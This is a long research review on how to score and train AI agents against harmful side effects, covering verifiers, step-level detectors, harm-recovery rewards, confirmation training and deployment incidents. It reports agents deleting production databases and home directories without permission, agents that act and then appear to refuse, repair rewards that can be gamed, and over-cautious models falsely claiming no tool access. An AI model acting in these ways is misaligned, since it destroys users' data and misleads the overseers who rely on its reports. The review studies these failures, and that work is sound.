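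The process score has two weaknesses as a penalty for harm. First, the same warranty lowers the score by 0.17 in a 10-point task but by only 0.05 in a 40-point task. Second, the score stays above 0 however large the side effect is. An agent that finishes the 10-point task but causes a side effect worth *m* points scores 10/(10 + *m*), so even if it does enormous damage, it gets a higher process score than an agent that earns no points. Both get an outcome score of 0.

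These scores cover whole runs, but the verifier's last stage also identifies the step where each failure occurred. A developer could use that information to subtract the loss at the step where the agent ticked the warranty box.

### How well does the verifier agree with people?

Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels on two sets of runs by a small web agent. Their own experts labeled 140 runs, and annotators managed by Browserbase labeled 106. The table gives false positive rates on the outcome, meaning the share of failed runs that each verifier passed:

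| Verifier | 140 runs | 106 runs |
|---|---|---|
| **WebVoyager, original model** | 45% | 60% |
| **WebVoyager, with GPT-5.2** | 10% | 28% |
| **WebJudge, original model** | 22% | 40% |
| **WebJudge, with GPT-5.2** | 7% | 26% |
| **Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2** | 1% | 8% |

Having few false positives is valuable in training because each one rewards a failure. The verifier produces few of them partly because it is strict, so it also rejects nearly a third of the successful runs in both sets.

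The paper claims that the verifier agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. Its Cohen's kappa with human outcome labels was 0.64 on the first set and 0.58 on the second. But the annotators gave the labels behind the 0.58 after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Their earlier, blind labels agreed with the verifier at a kappa of only 0.39, whereas two blind annotators agreed with each other at 0.57. Of the 34 outcome judgments that annotators changed after seeing the verifier's reasons, 31 went from success to failure. The verifier was probably right in many of these cases, since some annotators described real mistakes they had overlooked, but a persuasive explanation can also convince people when it is wrong.

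Rosset and colleagues never tested the side-effect pass separately, so none of these figures measure it. They only counted its flags, between 0.2 and 2 per 100 runs depending on the agent and the benchmark. At the rates for the agent in the labeled sets, all 246 labeled runs would contain about two flagged side effects. Even if the verifier missed every side effect, its agreement with people would hardly change.

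### Asking a model directly

To test judges on side effects, researchers need labels for them that are separate from success. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) provides such labels for 1,302 runs of web agents. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. An agent that buys the requested product along with several irrelevant ones would be marked for side effects whether or not it succeeded.

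Lù and colleagues then put the same questions to language models. For GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, they varied what the judge saw of the final page, in addition to the agent's actions and reasoning:

| Final page shown as | Correct among "success" verdicts | Correct among side-effect flags | Side effects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text outline and screenshot** | 62.1% | 6.5% | 31.9% |
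| **Text outline** | 61.5% | 7.2% | 70.8% |
| **Screenshot** | 64.5% | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| **Not shown** | 60.7% | 7.2% | 76.4% |

About 93% of side-effect flags were wrong. The reported percentages of side-effect runs caught are consistent with a total of 72 such runs. If the test covered all 1,106 held-out runs, 6.5% of them had side effects, so flagging runs at random would be right about as often as the judge was. Screenshots seem to have made the judge flag fewer runs without making its flags more accurate.

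Lù and colleagues suggest using these labels to penalise agents during training. With this judge, nearly all the penalties would fall on runs without side effects. Newer models may well do better, but a developer would have to test them on side effects specifically, because a judge can be much less accurate on side effects than on success. This one was right about 60% of the time when it reported a success.

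### Comparing the state before and after

A program can score a run without a judge if it can read the records that the agent changed. In all 507 business tasks of *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a program compares the final database with a correct one. This check finds duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects, and it allows the agent to reach the right result by any route.

Many checks look only at the fields the task mentions. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports 20 damaging runs of one task by three models. In 18 of them, the agent changed other text, such as a description or closing notes, but not the status field. The environment's check passed all 18, and only a comparison of the whole state caught the damage. In a few other runs, the agent appeared to refuse the task although it had already changed the record, so a judge reading the transcript would have called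 the run safe.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges the same gap in its own checks and cites AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, as one that does check for unintended changes. The paper tried to fill the gap afterwards by reviewing the requests its agents had sent. This couldn't cover the agent that used a web browser, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the record as one that opens a menu.

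A comparison of final states also misses an unrequested change that the agent later reversed, but the write-by-write check in *Task Success Is Not Enough* catches it. Among 2,211 runs by 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorised write. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward Alice's email when two of her emails have the same subject. For these requests, the benchmark counts any write before asking as a violation, even if the agent guesses correctly. On tasks with only one reasonable reading, the figure was 4.1%.

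These checks are more reliable than a judge, but they suit benchmarks better than live shops, where the developer has only the screenshots and actions.

### Labelling single actions

Assigning step rewards requires identifying which actions were wrong. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (February 2026), Ning, Jones and colleagues had three people label each of 2,264 actions by computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with mouse and keyboard. An action is misaligned if it follows an attacker's instructions, causes unauthorised or unwanted consequences, or has nothing to do with the task. An inefficient or unsuccessful action can still be aligned. The annotators marked 1,000 actions as misaligned and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84.

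More than half of those came from attacks. In runs collected from existing safety tests, Ning and colleagues found only 158 misaligned actions that arose from the agent itself, and about a sixth of these (roughly 26) were harmful. The dataset contains 210 harmful actions that arose from the agent, so most must be synthetic. To make the synthetic ones, a language model chose a plausible mistake, an agent carried it out as a separate task, and the researchers spliced the result into an ordinary run. In one example, the user wants the subtitles extracted from a video, and the agent extracts them but then deletes the video to tidy up.

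Their detector, DeAction, judges each action before it runs. A quick check approves the obvious ones, and a slower analysis predicts the consequences of the rest. With its best model, 89.9% of its flags were correct and it caught 76.8% of misaligned actions. A breakdown by type shows where it struggles:

| Type of misaligned action | Share caught |
|---|---|
| **Following an attacker's instructions** | 89.9% |
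| **Harmful, without an attack** | 73.8% |
| **Irrelevant but harmless** | 67.7% |

It caught 72.5% of actions that arose without an attack in synthetic runs and 66.5% in collected ones, so the synthetic mistakes were only slightly easier to find.

For a step reward, distinguishing harmful actions from irrelevant ones is the harder problem. When DeAction also classified the actions it flagged, only 40.6% of those it labeled harmful were actually harmful. An agent should lose a little reward for wasting a step by opening an irrelevant program, but a lot for deleting the user's video. Penalties based on these labels would often mix up the two cases.

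The 89.9% also depends on the dataset, in which 44% of actions are misaligned. DeAction wrongly flagged about 7% of aligned actions. If only 1% of actions in ordinary use were misaligned, about nine in ten flags would be false. That is tolerable in a guard, which only prompts the agent to reconsider. On ordinary desktop tasks, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the success rates of three agents changed by −2.2 to +4.7 percentage points. In training, however, each false flag would lower the reward for a good action.

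### Harm from ordinary instructions

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (February 2026) actively searched for harmful runs. A language model slightly reworded a harmless desktop task to make a mistake more likely, while keeping the request realistic. An agent then carried out the task, and if no harm resulted, the model tried another wording, up to ten times. One task was to create a new account with limited access to a server. After a small change in wording, the agent switched on password logins for the whole system, which made every account easier to attack.

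The search led Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm from 72.5% of starting points for tasks within the operating system and 60.8% for tasks across several apps. The original wording of these tasks had caused no harm in repeated runs. The percentages measure how often a persistent search succeeds, not how often the agent does harm in normal use.

One model summarises each step of a run from the screenshots, and another looks for harmful behaviour and rates its severity. Jones and colleagues report a true positive rate of 79.5% and a true negative rate of 98%, but these names are misleading because people checked runs that the evaluator had already labelled. They agreed with 79.5% of its "harmful" labels and 49 of 50 "safe" labels. The share of all harmful runs that the evaluator catches is therefore unknown.

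The evaluator's alarms were less reliable in some groups. In one test on Claude 4.5 Opus, the evaluator reported harm for 93.3% of the starting points, but people confirmed it for 56.7%.

The study also excludes slips, such as an agent clicking "Delete" when it meant to click "Save", because Jones and colleagues want cases where the agent deliberately pursued a harmful result after misreading what the user wanted. That limit is sensible for studying misjudgment, but a step reward has to cover slips too, because the file is lost whether or not the agent meant to delete it.

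### Scoring what comes after the harm

Once the agent has deleted the video or leaked a file, its next steps also need scores. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, an April 2026 study, treat the repair as a task of its own. The agent starts in a harmful state *s<sub>h</sub>* and should choose the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]\quad\text{with } s_0=s_h \text{ and } s_T \text{ safe}$$

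where τ is the sequence of states and actions from the harm to the end of the repair, and *R* scores how well people would say the agent repaired it. They assume that something else has already detected the harm.

To learn *R*, Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons in which people read about an accident and chose between two written repair plans. People also rated each plan on eight qualities, including speed, side harms and how well it would prevent a repeat. They tended to prefer quick, targeted repairs over thorough ones. People who judged the same pair often disagreed (kappa = 0.15), and Li and colleagues attribute this to real differences in values. A single reward for good repairs would therefore suit some users badly.

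They trained a small model on these choices and used it to pick the best of ten plans by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 50 accidents staged on a real desktop system, people compared the repairs from the selected plans with repairs by the same agent without the selection. A statistical model fitted to these comparisons estimates a 67% chance that a person prefers the selected repair. The estimate was 61% when plans were chosen with a written rubric instead.

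In one staged accident, the agent had posted a sheet of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. It then deleted the message, checked who still had access, shared the sheet in the right channel and told the people concerned. Li and colleagues accept that some harm can only be reduced.

*R* covers only what happens after the accident, so it doesn't penalize causing it. A developer can't simply add *R* to a penalty for the harm, because the model learned from comparisons between plans, and adding 5 to every plan's score would leave those comparisons unchanged. If the harm counts as a loss of 8, a developer can tell from *R* which repair is better, but not whether it makes up for 2 or 7 of that loss.

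### Should a repair cancel the penalty?

Suppose an agent has to tidy a shared folder, which is worth 1, and deletes a colleague's file along the way. The loss is 8 if the file stays deleted. If the agent restores last night's backup, a loss of 1 remains because today's edits are gone. The reward for the run depends on how the developer credits the repair:

| Rule | No deletion | Deletes the file and leaves it | Deletes the file and restores it |
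|---|---|---|---|
| **No credit** | 1 | −7 | −7 |
| **Full cancellation** | 1 | −7 | 1 |
| **Full cancellation, plus 0.5 for a good repair** | 1 | −7 | 1.5 |
| **Credit for the loss recovered** | 1 | −7 | 0 |

If a repair earns no credit, as under some impact penalties, the agent gains nothing by restoring the file. If a repair cancels the whole penalty, the agent has a reason to restore the file but none to avoid deleting it, even though the colleague has lost a day's edits. Adding any bonus for a good repair gives the highest score to a run in which the agent deletes the file and then restores it.

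Even without a bonus, a repair credit that fully cancels the penalty can reward harm, because graders miss some harms. Suppose the grader notices 74% of harmful deletions, roughly DeAction's detection rate for harm that occurs without an attack, but always notices the repair, because the agent benefits from reporting it. The average penalty is 5.9 and the credit is 8. Deleting and restoring the file earns 3.1 on average, about three times as much as doing the task properly.

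Crediting a repair only for the loss it recovers avoids both problems if the credit is tied to the penalty. After each step, the grader estimates the remaining loss and subtracts any increase from the step's reward or adds back any decrease. If the grader misses the deletion, its estimate never rises, so it adds nothing back when the file returns. Over the whole run, the total deduction equals the grader's final estimate of the remaining loss. This works like potential-based shaping, except that the final loss stays in the total.

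Existing labels differ on whether a side effect still counts after the agent repairs it. Ning and colleagues mark a harmful action as misaligned and a later attempt to correct it as aligned, which suits scoring each step separately. The Universal Verifier's list of failures counts only lasting changes as side effects, so an agent that adds a warranty and removes it before paying may not be penalized. That seems right for a cart. *Task Success Is Not Enough* still counts an unauthorised write after the agent reverses it, which makes more sense for an email or a change that others might have acted on.

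For databases, a program can measure part of what the rule needs. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes tests that compare the database before and after the agent's work, then run the database's own recovery procedure. The tests record the initial damage separately from planted records still missing or altered after recovery. They never treat the agent's own account as evidence, which is sensible because an agent penalised only for the accidents it reports can avoid the penalty by not reporting them.

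The tests run the recovery procedure themselves, so they measure what can be recovered, not whether the agent would have tried to recover it. A developer who wants to credit the agent has to let it attempt the repair and then measure the remaining loss. For a file leaked in a message, that loss depends on who opened the file before the agent deleted the message. An access log may show that nobody did, but without one, the agent should get little or no credit for the deletion.

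## Does training on these signals make agents more careful?

Developers have begun to train agents to leave users' files alone and to ask before they send anything or make a payment. This training works well in the situations it covers, but the habits carry over poorly to new situations. An agent can also look safer simply because it does less.

### Rewarding Codex for keeping the user's edits

Coding agents often work in folders that their users are editing at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered such edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore simulated a user who made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and rewarded the agent if it didn't revert them during the run. Because the reward depends on the whole run, it doesn't identify which command destroyed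 an edit. OpenAI doesn't explain how large the reward was or how it combined with the reward for finishing the coding task.

OpenAI then built a test of how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A harder test appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). After a long run, the agent has to undo its own work without touching the user's, a task for which OpenAI had also trained it. The table adds scores from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026):

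| Model | First test: destructive actions avoided | Harder test: user's work preserved | Harder test: own work fully undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-Codex** | 0.66 | – | – |
| **GPT-5.1-Codex** | 0.70 | – | – |
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max** | 0.75 | – | – |
| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| **GPT-5.3-Codex** | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| **GPT-5.4 Thinking** | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

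The first column shows clear progress, but it's hard to tell how much of it is due to the simulated user. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model for which OpenAI describes this training, scored 0.05 higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. That model had already gained 0.04 over GPT-5-Codex, apparently without the training. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases, but if there were 200, a difference of 0.05 would be about one standard error.

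The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and a new prompt, in the Codex command-line program, telling the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The prompt may account for part of the jump. The models also differ, and OpenAI never compares one model with and without the simulated user.

GPT-5.3-Codex's results are the most informative. It did much better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the first test but worse on the harder one, where it almost always lost some of the user's work. Avoiding a revert when the user's edits conflict with its own is apparently a different skill from working out many steps later who made which changes. Scores for the second skill rose once OpenAI trained for it. Most of GPT-5.5's further gain was in undoing its own work, while its score for preserving the user's work rose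 only from 0.53 to 0.57.

OpenAI also tests whether models ask for confirmation while operating a computer. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 for other actions. GPT-5.2 Thinking had already scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.94, so the test leaves little room to show improvement. Since GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI has put the confirmation rules in the model's instructions, where developers can adjust them, so scores from that model onward measure how well a model follows rules it is given.

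High scores on these tests don't guarantee restraint elsewhere. In other coding tests, OpenAI found that the later GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### EffectWorld: an office with checkable rules

Kovalenko and Redchych ran the comparison that is missing for Codex, testing the same model before and after training. They also tested it on tools it had never seen. Their environment, EffectWorld, simulates an office assistant with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool has one of four declared effects, and each effect implies a rule:

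| Effect | Office example | Shop example | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure:** computes an answer without looking at any records | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Estimate a delivery time | Don't call it for a value you already know |
| **Read:** looks at records without changing them | Find events | Search products | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| **Write:** makes a change that someone can correct later | Move an event | Add to cart | Read the record first |
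| **Destructive:** deletes data, reaches people or moves money | Send an email | Place an order | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

The declarations also state which records a tool reads and writes, and whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once. Moving an event to Friday twice is harmless, but creating it twice puts two events in the calendar.

To check a run, a program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the simulated office. It looks for three violations:

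- a destructive call without a proposal that the user confirmed
- a repeated write that duplicates something
- a write to a record that the agent hasn't read

A task counts as a success only if the run contains none of these, makes the requested changes and no others, and gives the required facts in its final answer. No language model judges the run and nobody labels it by hand. The replay also identifies the exact call that broke a rule, so it could supply step rewards. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using it as a reward in reinforcement learning but haven't done so.

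The check is only as reliable as the declarations and the simulated user. The simulated user follows a script and confirms every proposal it recognises, even one to delete the wrong event. An agent can therefore follow the confirmation rule and still do damage. The same can happen with a real user who is tired and approves every prompt.

### Learning from correct runs

The program that generates the tasks also generates a correct solution for each, so the model can be trained by supervised fine-tuning, without a reward. It learns to reproduce the correct runs turn by turn, including turns where it stops to ask. Kovalenko and Redchych used 2,988 office tasks, each in two formats, and about 15,000 tool-use examples from public collections. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and they trained only a small set of added weights.

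On 498 new office tasks of the same kinds used in training, the original model made 94 destructive calls without asking for confirmation. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email. After training, it made no destructive calls without confirmation, and its success rate rose from 52.6% to over 99%.

On a harder set of 775 tasks, which added unrelated tools and eight new kinds of request, violations of the three rules fell from about 116 before training to three after, and success rose from 51.7% to 81.5%. The trained model was also less likely to ask needlessly. When the user wanted an event cancelled and said there was no need to ask, the original model succeeded in 32% of cases and the trained model in 100%.

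The model didn't learn to notice when a request was ambiguous. If two contacts had the same first name, the agent was supposed to ask which one the user meant, and a correct guess counted as a failure. No version of the model, trained or untrained, ever succeeded at this. The first version that Kovalenko and Redchych trained invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 such tasks about scheduling a meeting. The training data contained no examples of how to solve this problem.

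When two events had the same title, the same version deleted the wrong one in 12 of 29 cases. It committed only about two violations across the 775 tasks, so nearly all these deletions must have followed a confirmation. The agent had learned to ask before deleting an event but not to check that it was the right one.

### The unseen shop

The third set contains 547 tasks in an online shop, whose 17 tools never appear in training. The rules are the same, and the agent's instructions state them. An agent that has learned to confirm before doing anything irreversible should therefore confirm before a purchase.

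Training raised the success rate in the shop from 74.4% to 82.6%, but the number of unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds rose from 7 to 24. Success at buying an item fell from 75% for the original model to between 21% and 39% for the versions from the first stage of training that Kovalenko and Redchych examined most closely. In some runs, the agent paid without asking, then paid again when the user objected to the wording of its answer. The trained models also often changed a delivery address without reading the order first.

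The average success rate doesn't show this trade-off. Over the 547 tasks, the trained model completed about 45 more than the original but also made 17 more unconfirmed destructive calls. If a completed task is worth 1, training did more harm than good in the shop if those extra calls caused an average loss above about 2.6 each. If a wrong call loses 8, as in the printer cartridge example, the average would reach that level if about a third of the extra calls were wrong.

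Kovalenko and Redchych think the model learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. Its input included each tool's name, description and parameters, but not the declared effects. So they trained another version with the effects written into the descriptions, and renamed the office tools in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. The agent paid after a confirmation in 50% of purchase tasks, up from 32%. Renaming the tools in every example might work better, but nobody has tested that here.

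Three other small models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Success in the shop, before → after | Unconfirmed destructive calls, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | 74% → 83% | 7 → 24 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 13% → 54% | 1 → 45 |
| **Phi-4-mini** | 14% → 40% | 2 → 6 |
| **Falcon3-3B** | 8% → 35% | 2 → 39 |

The last three rows make the training look worse than it is, because the untrained models completed so few tasks that they probably rarely reached payment. Qwen3-4B is the fairer test because it could already shop before training, and it also became less careful.

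All four models are much smaller than those behind commercial agents, so larger ones may generalise better. But GPT-5.3-Codex also did well in one situation and badly in a related one, which suggests that size alone doesn't solve the problem.

### Do examples of mistakes help?

Up to this point, the model had been trained only on examples of what to do. Kovalenko and Redchych also built about 7,600 pairs, each with a good and a bad next turn for the same history. In one type of pair, the good turn asks for confirmation and the bad turn makes the destructive call immediately. Such a pair is close to a step-level penalty because it targets a single action in a particular state.

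One way to use the bad turns is unlikelihood training, which adds this term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\ln(1-p_t)$$

Here *S* is the part of the bad turn that differs from the good one, |*S*| is its number of tokens, and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability the model gives token *t*. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 2.30 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 0.11. The penalty depends on how likely the mistake is but not on how much harm it does, so an unneeded search and an unconfirmed payment have the same weight.

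They also tried negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of the bad turn relative to a frozen copy of the model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches the model to prefer the good turn to the bad one. All versions started from the same trained model and continued for 300 steps. A control group continued with correct examples only, so any difference should come from the bad turns:

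| Further training | Success, harder office tasks | Success, shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls, shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct examples only** | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| **Unlikelihood** | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| **NPO** | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| **DPO** | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the negative examples added nothing over the positive ones. That is right for task success, which fell in both sets. The last column looks more favourable, since all three methods reduced unconfirmed calls.

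Two further tests suggest that the examples of unconfirmed calls don't explain that reduction for unlikelihood training. Besides the EffectWorld pairs, the training data included 996 pairs from public collections, in which the good turn calls a tool and the bad turn refuses. A model trained without these refusal pairs made 23 unconfirmed calls, almost the same as the control's 24. A model trained on only the refusal pairs, which have nothing to do with confirmation, made 16.

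NPO's result isn't stable either. When Kovalenko and Redchych repeated the training with a different random seed, the agent made 53 unconfirmed calls instead of 16.

DPO provides the strongest evidence that agents can learn from mistakes. It committed no violations on the harder office tasks and made fewer unconfirmed calls in the shop than even the original model. But it avoided 19 unconfirmed calls while completing about 91 fewer shop tasks than the control. That trade is worthwhile only if each of those calls would have caused a loss worth nearly five completed tasks. DPO was also run with only one seed.

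Training against the bad turns can also hurt correct behaviour that resembles them. One type of pair penalises handling items one at a time when a single call could handle all of them. After unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

An earlier attempt failed more severely. The penalty covered the whole bad turn, including the tag that closes a tool call, which every correct call also needs. This and two other errors in the formulas produced models that left many of their tool calls unclosed. The training curves looked fine because the penalty had gone to zero, and the fault appeared only on new tasks. A step penalty therefore has to apply only to the part of the action that makes it wrong.

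### Has anyone isolated a step penalty?

Of these experiments, the comparison with a control comes closest to a clean test of penalising single steps, but it doesn't test the penalties a developer would want for irreversible actions. At most 400 of the 7,600 pairs concern unconfirmed destructive calls, because Kovalenko and Redchych capped each type of EffectWorld pair at that number. Most of the others concern wasted calls, wrong arguments and similar mistakes. The penalty also doesn't increase with the harm a mistake causes.

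The reinforcement-learning evidence is less direct. OpenAI's reward for Codex and the reward for the tutoring agent, which loses its entire reward after one forbidden change, both cover a whole run rather than individual steps. Sha and colleagues reward their agent both for asking a question and for following the answer, so their results can't separate the effects of the two rewards.

*RLVP* comes closer to showing that training makes agents more careful, since its penalty for broken rules reduced harmful actions. But the model rarely solved its tasks, so the result doesn't show whether an agent can avoid harmful actions and still complete its work.

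A cleaner experiment would train two copies of an agent in the same resettable shop. Both would receive a penalty of 8 for a wrong order, the first at the step that placed the order and the second at the end of the run. If the first copy learned sooner to review the cart, or placed fewer wrong orders while learning, the timing of the penalty would explain the difference. A third copy trained without the penalty would show the effect of the penalty itself.

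### When caution turns into inaction

Training data unrelated to safety can make a model over-cautious. About 780 of the public examples in the first training set, less than 4% of the data, contained phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". On 400 simple prompts from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, the original model always called a tool. The model trained on this data answered 374 of them without a call. In 255 cases, it wrote that it had no access to a tool it had just been given.

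The office tests did not reveal this, since the same model solved over 99% of them. After Kovalenko and Redchych removed such examples and limited other examples without tool calls, the model called a tool for all 400 prompts. But it also became worse at declining requests that none of its tools could handle, because the filter had removed examples of declining them too.

They then tried two ways of teaching the model when to decline. One version saw tasks for which the necessary tool was missing. The other saw requests with tools that were on the right topic but couldn't do the job, such as a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest. The last column of the table gives the share of unsuitable requests that each version correctly declined on the public test:

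| Version of Qwen3-4B | Success in the shop | Unconfirmed destructive calls | Unsuitable requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 74.4% | 7 | 88.8% |
| **Trained on the filtered data** | 82.6% | 24 | 75.0% |
| **Also trained to decline when a tool is missing** | 77.9% | 42 | 75.0% |
| **Also trained to decline when a tool doesn't fit** | 73.9% | 64 | 89.6% |

Learning to decline made neither version more careful about payments. The version that became best at rejecting unsuitable requests also made the most unconfirmed calls, and its success at refunding delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suspect that the model learned from the contrast between "this tool fits" and "this tool doesn't fit" to act at once whenever a tool did fit. Training a model to choose between acting and declining can make it worse at asking first.

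Smaller models applied the lesson about missing tools more broadly. After training on the examples of declining, Falcon3-3B went from an average of 6.20 tool calls per task in the shop to 0.01. It committed no violations there, but its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%. Ranking agents by fewest harmful actions would put it first, even though it had almost stopped using its tools.

Models can also learn to ask too often. Sha and colleagues' larger model learned to ask before sensitive calls but became much worse on a public tool-calling test. EffectWorld's training rarely caused this problem. Kovalenko and Redchych examined 122 public prompts that the original model answered correctly and the trained one didn't, and the trained model had replied with a question to only five of them. This may be because EffectWorld's correct runs include many ordinary reads and writes that go ahead without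 a question, so the model also practises not asking.

OpenAI measures over-caution separately from safety by tracking how often its models request unnecessary confirmations in conversations that resemble real use. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports fewer destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol and fewer refusals of harmless requests. If independent tests confirm this, a developer can reduce both faults at once. But the two claims come from different tests, and a model that refuses fewer harmless questions could still stop unnecessarily when it reaches a checkout.

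## What do deployed agents and developers' own tests show?

Developers choose the situations in which they train and test an agent, but users choose how to use it after release. In 2026, coding agents destroyed a company's customer records and some users' personal files. OpenAI and Anthropic also published tests of how readily their models take destructive actions like these.

### One call to a cloud provider

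On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS. Car rental firms use the small company's software for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives founder Jer Crane's account of the incident. A single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, deleted the database and its backups, and it all took nine seconds. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to pick up their cars.

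Reports differ on how much of the data PocketOS later got back. Whether the call belongs in R3 or R4 of Waghmare and Sufi's classes depends on that amount, but the agent should have asked first in either case.

The headline comes from the agent's later "confession", which is poor evidence of why it made the call. A language model asked to explain an accident writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, and a full confession is plausible whatever the cause. The agent may have knowingly broken the rules, as the confession suggests, or it may have mistaken the production database for a test copy. It isn't clear from Crane's account which happened.

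An explanation is more useful if someone can check it. In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation, which points to a deletion command in the log. The command lists three project folders and then "~/", the shorthand for the user's entire home directory. Anyone with the log can see that this would delete the files, but they can't tell from it why the model included "~/".

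### GPT-5.6 and the home directory

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Willison (2026) quotes the findings of Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. Most of the deletions happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or auto review, an automatic check that rejects high-risk actions. The agent had tried to redefine the HOME environment variable to get a temporary directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake.

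According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer reported that a sub-agent got the value of HOME wrong during a cleanup and deleted most of his home directory. HOME is a variable that normally holds that directory's location. To keep a test away from the user's files, an agent can point HOME at a temporary folder, run the test, and then delete whatever HOME points to. In Shumer's case, it looks as if the new value didn't reach the cleanup command, as can happen when a command runs in a fresh shell, so HOME still pointed to his real files.

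OpenAI first responded in July, when it updated its documentation, steered users towards safer permission modes, began adding safeguards and promised a post-mortem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* reports that OpenAI later told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on risky deletions, and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that the new check verifies a deletion's target before the command runs.

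These second-hand summaries don't specify the size of the new reward or whether it scores single commands or whole runs, and they include no results. Since OpenAI changed the instructions, the checks and the training together, a drop in deletions wouldn't show which change caused it.

### Counting accidents

OpenAI calls these deletions extremely rare but hasn't said in how many sessions one could have happened, which is needed to calculate a rate. Public incident databases can't supply that number either. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an AI-generated entry based on press coverage. It probably overlaps with the AI Incident Database's entry, so adding up entries could count the same accident twice. Accidents that users quietly repaired from a backup may never appear. The entries are useful for finding cases to examine, but not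 for comparing models.

A developer that monitors its model can measure how often a problem occurs, but the rate can still mislead. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's wiki page about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one model output, and a long session can contain hundreds. If the true rate were 0.01% and the cases were spread evenly, about 3% of sessions with 300 completions would contain one. The figure also covers circumvented restrictions, not deletions.

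### Anthropic's production test

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview describes two tests of destructive behaviour. In the first, the agent takes over a half-finished job in a simulated production system. It is under time pressure, can't reach a person for advice, and has a task that is hard to finish without side effects. Another language model writes the tool results, as in ToolEmu.

Mythos Preview failed in 0.8% of cases. In 0.3% it took a destructive action that nobody had authorised, and in the other 0.5% it was ineffective, meaning it gave up before properly looking for a safe solution.

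The card shows other models' results only in a chart. hugobowne gives total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. These totals include ineffective runs, so the share of runs in which Opus 4.5 destroyed something may be lower than 25.0%.

### Replaying real sessions

The second test uses Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs. Anthropic cut each session off just before the destructive action, had each model being tested propose one next action, and asked a language model to judge it.

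Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6, both on sessions recorded from Opus 4.6 and on sessions recorded from versions of Mythos Preview. On one wiki page, hugobowne gives rates of 18–25% for Mythos Preview and 40–48% for Opus 4.6. On another page of the same wiki, *Claude Code*, hugobowne gives about 15% and 40% for the Opus 4.6 recordings. These readings of the chart are rough, since 15% falls outside the 18–25% range. Anthropic's text confirms only that Mythos Preview did better and that all the rates were below 50%.

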